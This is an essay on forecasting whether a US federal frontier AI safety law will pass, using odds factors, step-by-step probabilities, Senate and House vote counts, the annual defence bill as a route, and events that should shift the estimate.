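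Many bills are introduced only to make a point, so a serious frontier AI bill differs from the typical bill. A forecaster can adjust for this using odds, the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. A 2% chance gives odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by a factor for each important feature of the bill. A factor of 6 for leadership support, for example, means that such support is six times as common among bills that pass as among bills that fail.

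If the new Democratic leaders back a frontier bill (a factor of 6), it has sponsors from both parties (2), and the president is hostile to binding rules (one quarter), the odds become 0.02 × 6 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.06, or a probability of about 6%. These factors are guesses, and multiplying them overstates the odds if they overlap, since leaders often support a bill partly because it already has sponsors from both parties. Attaching the bill to must-pass legislation would change the odds more than any of these factors, so that route needs its own estimate.

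### Multiplying the steps

A second method is to follow a standalone bill through Congress. The figures below are illustrative and cover two cases. In the first, Trump criticises the bill or says nothing about it, and in the second, he endorses it.

| Step | Without endorsement | With endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves the bill | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The House passes it, given committee approval | 0.7 | 0.9 |
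| It gets 60 Senate votes, given House passage | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The president signs it, given passage by both chambers | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Each figure assumes that the bill has already passed the step before, so the chance of a signature can be as high as 0.4 even under a president who opposes robust regulation. A bill that reaches his desk already has the support of at least four Republican senators, probably because its sponsors dropped the parts he would have hated most. An estimate that Trump would sign only 15% of the frontier bills members have proposed would include his opposition to bills that could never have passed the Senate. Using it for the last step would make the total too low, at 2%.

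The figure of 0.7 for the House floor is fairly high because Democrats will control the schedule from January, and a bill that their own committee chair has approved should then have a much easier path. Saxena found eleven AI bills waiting for a floor vote in September, but a Republican Speaker controlled the schedule at that time and an election was seven weeks away.

The Senate is the step with the lowest probability, so it is the best place for a sponsor to work. Raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the overall probability by a third, to 6.7%. The same 0.1 increase on the House floor would raise the overall probability by only a seventh.

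The method can also compare bills of different strengths. Suppose a bill limited to disclosure and incident reporting had a 0.5 chance in the Senate and a 0.6 chance of a signature, with the House figures unchanged. Its chance of becoming law would be about 13%, two and a half times that of the stronger bill. Leaving aside any effect on later laws, the stronger bill would be the better choice only if it gave more than two and a half times as much protection.

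### What the president's support would change

If Trump's endorsement raised only the chance that he signs the bill, the bill's overall chance of becoming law would rise from 5% to 12%. Most of the increase to 43% comes from Congress being more likely to pass it, mainly because Republican senators could vote for it without defying him.

This makes even a small chance of an endorsement important. If there is a 10% chance that he endorses a bill, its overall chance of passing is 0.1 × 0.43 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 9%. Almost half of that comes from the case in which he endorses it. A sponsor with good contacts in the White House could therefore reasonably spend as much time there as on the whole Senate.

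### Counting Republican votes in January

The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes, and it counts independents who sit with the Democrats as Democrats.

| Vote | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | At least 218 | None |
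| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | At least 218 | Up to 72 |

Every Democratic senator who votes no raises both Senate figures by one. In the House, the number of Republicans needed for an override is 290 minus the number of Democrats who vote yes. For example, if 240 Democrats voted yes, an override would need 50 Republicans.

At least five House Republicans (Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin, Maloy and Nathaniel Moran of Texas) have backed giving the federal government the power to stop a dangerous AI model. Moran's bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, Roll Call reported. Overriding a veto might require the votes of about 50 House Republicans.

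Support from four Republican senators is easier to imagine. Josh Hawley has a bill for compulsory testing, Thune has his own frontier bill, and John Kennedy of Louisiana announced a kill-switch bill in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). But these are three different policies, and a sponsor still has to find one text that four Republicans would support.

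### The route through the defence bill

Congress usually finishes the annual defense authorization bill in December. The House passed the 2026 bill in December 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025), and the next one was close to passing in December 2026. A frontier AI clause left out of that bill will probably have to wait for the following one, in late 2027.

Some AI measures fit this bill better than others. In March 2026 Schiff was considering using it to limit autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Those limits concern the military directly. A duty on commercial developers fits less well, and the committees that oversee commerce would want a say in it. A sponsor could improve the fit by limiting the duty to models the armed forces buy, or to reports of incidents that threaten national security.

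Suppose, for illustration, that a narrow reporting clause has a 0.35 chance of getting into either chamber's version and then a 0.3 chance of surviving the final negotiations, and that the whole bill has a 0.97 chance of becoming law. The clause would have about a 10% chance of passing, twice the figure for a broad standalone bill. The negotiations are the hardest step to judge. In 2025 neither the GAIN AI Act on chip sales nor the attempt at preemption made it into the final bill, but a year later the House text included three chip bills. Those bills had bipartisan support and a scandal at Nvidia in their favour, advantages a reporting clause might lack.

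The president's veto is also weaker against the annual defence bill. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for online companies. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. But Trump had only about three weeks left in office then, so Republicans might be less willing to defy him in 2027.

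The 5% and the 10% should not simply be added, because they concern different laws and the same political changes would help or hurt both. A sponsor can still pursue both routes at once by introducing the broad bill early in 2027 and keeping one clause ready for the defence bill.

### Two forecasts for the new Congress

Londono, of the Cato Institute, thinks the new Congress wants "heavy-handed" regulation but that the threat of a veto will favour light-touch legislation. Smith, writing for Lawfare, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Hashim and colleagues see an opportunity for a strong bill because politicians have moved from vague statements to detailed texts within a few months, though they don't predict that one will pass.

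The vote count supports Londono, because passing a bill that Trump will sign takes far fewer Republicans than overriding his veto. But Londono's view of what can pass may be too narrow. Three House Republicans sponsored a bill to let the government suspend a model for months and imprison people who wilfully ignored the order. The bill also gave developers uniform rules, so Republicans may accept strong powers in exchange for preemption of state laws.

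Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. This is weak evidence about a frontier bill's chances, since investors could have been worried about data centres, export controls or hostile hearings instead.

Neither forecast gives a probability or a date, so it will be hard to tell later which was right. If a law only made companies publish safety plans, Smith could count it as a federal standard and Londono could count it as light-touch legislation. A better question is whether, by January 3, 2029, a federal statute will require at least one frontier developer to undergo an outside assessment of catastrophic risk. A forecaster could ask the same question separately about disclosure, licensing and a power to block a release.

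### Events that should change the estimate

| Event | Step it affects most | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte joins a 2027 bill | Senate votes | Higher, because other Republicans could follow him |
| Trump endorses or attacks a bill by name | Senate votes and signature | Large in either direction |
| A company misses the accord's December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor, and the White House does nothing | Senate votes | Higher, because voluntary promises look weaker |
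| California passes a strict new frontier law | Senate votes | Higher for a bill with preemption, little change for others |
| A court strikes down a state frontier law | Senate votes | Lower, because developers need a federal law less |
| A Republican introduces Anthropic's draft bill | All | Higher for some federal law, lower for a strong one |
| An AI system causes many deaths | All | Much higher, perhaps for only a few months |

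California may provide the earliest test. Newsweek reported that on the first day of the state's new session, legislators introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so a forecaster should wait for a committee vote before changing an estimate much.

Anthropic's draft might attract Republicans who would reject the current bills, but Hashim warned that it could close the policy window and prevent stronger regulation later. Introducing the draft should therefore make a federal AI law more likely, but a law with binding safety standards less likely.

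### Common errors

A party whip's opinion about the schedule is usually better evidence than a sponsor's hopes for a bill. On September 10, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill "as early as next week". Five days later John Barrasso, the Senate Republican whip, told reporters that he didn't see a solution that was "going to have a vote", and he was right.

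Counting every senator who wants AI legislation can overstate the support for any one bill. Hawley, Kennedy and Bernie Sanders all wanted legislation in September, but Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, which neither of the others had proposed. If the three back separate bills, each bill may get only one of their votes.

A vague question makes a forecast hard to judge. In December 2026, for example, Congress was about to restrict chip exports. A forecaster who had predicted "a federal AI restriction" that year could claim success even though no developer had a new duty.

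**Treating the result as precise.** The true total is about 2% if every figure in the standalone estimate is 0.1 too high, and about 11% if every figure is 0.1 too low. A forecast should give that range. The range is still useful, because a campaign that can make only one attempt should probably choose a different bill at 2% but might reasonably try at 11%.
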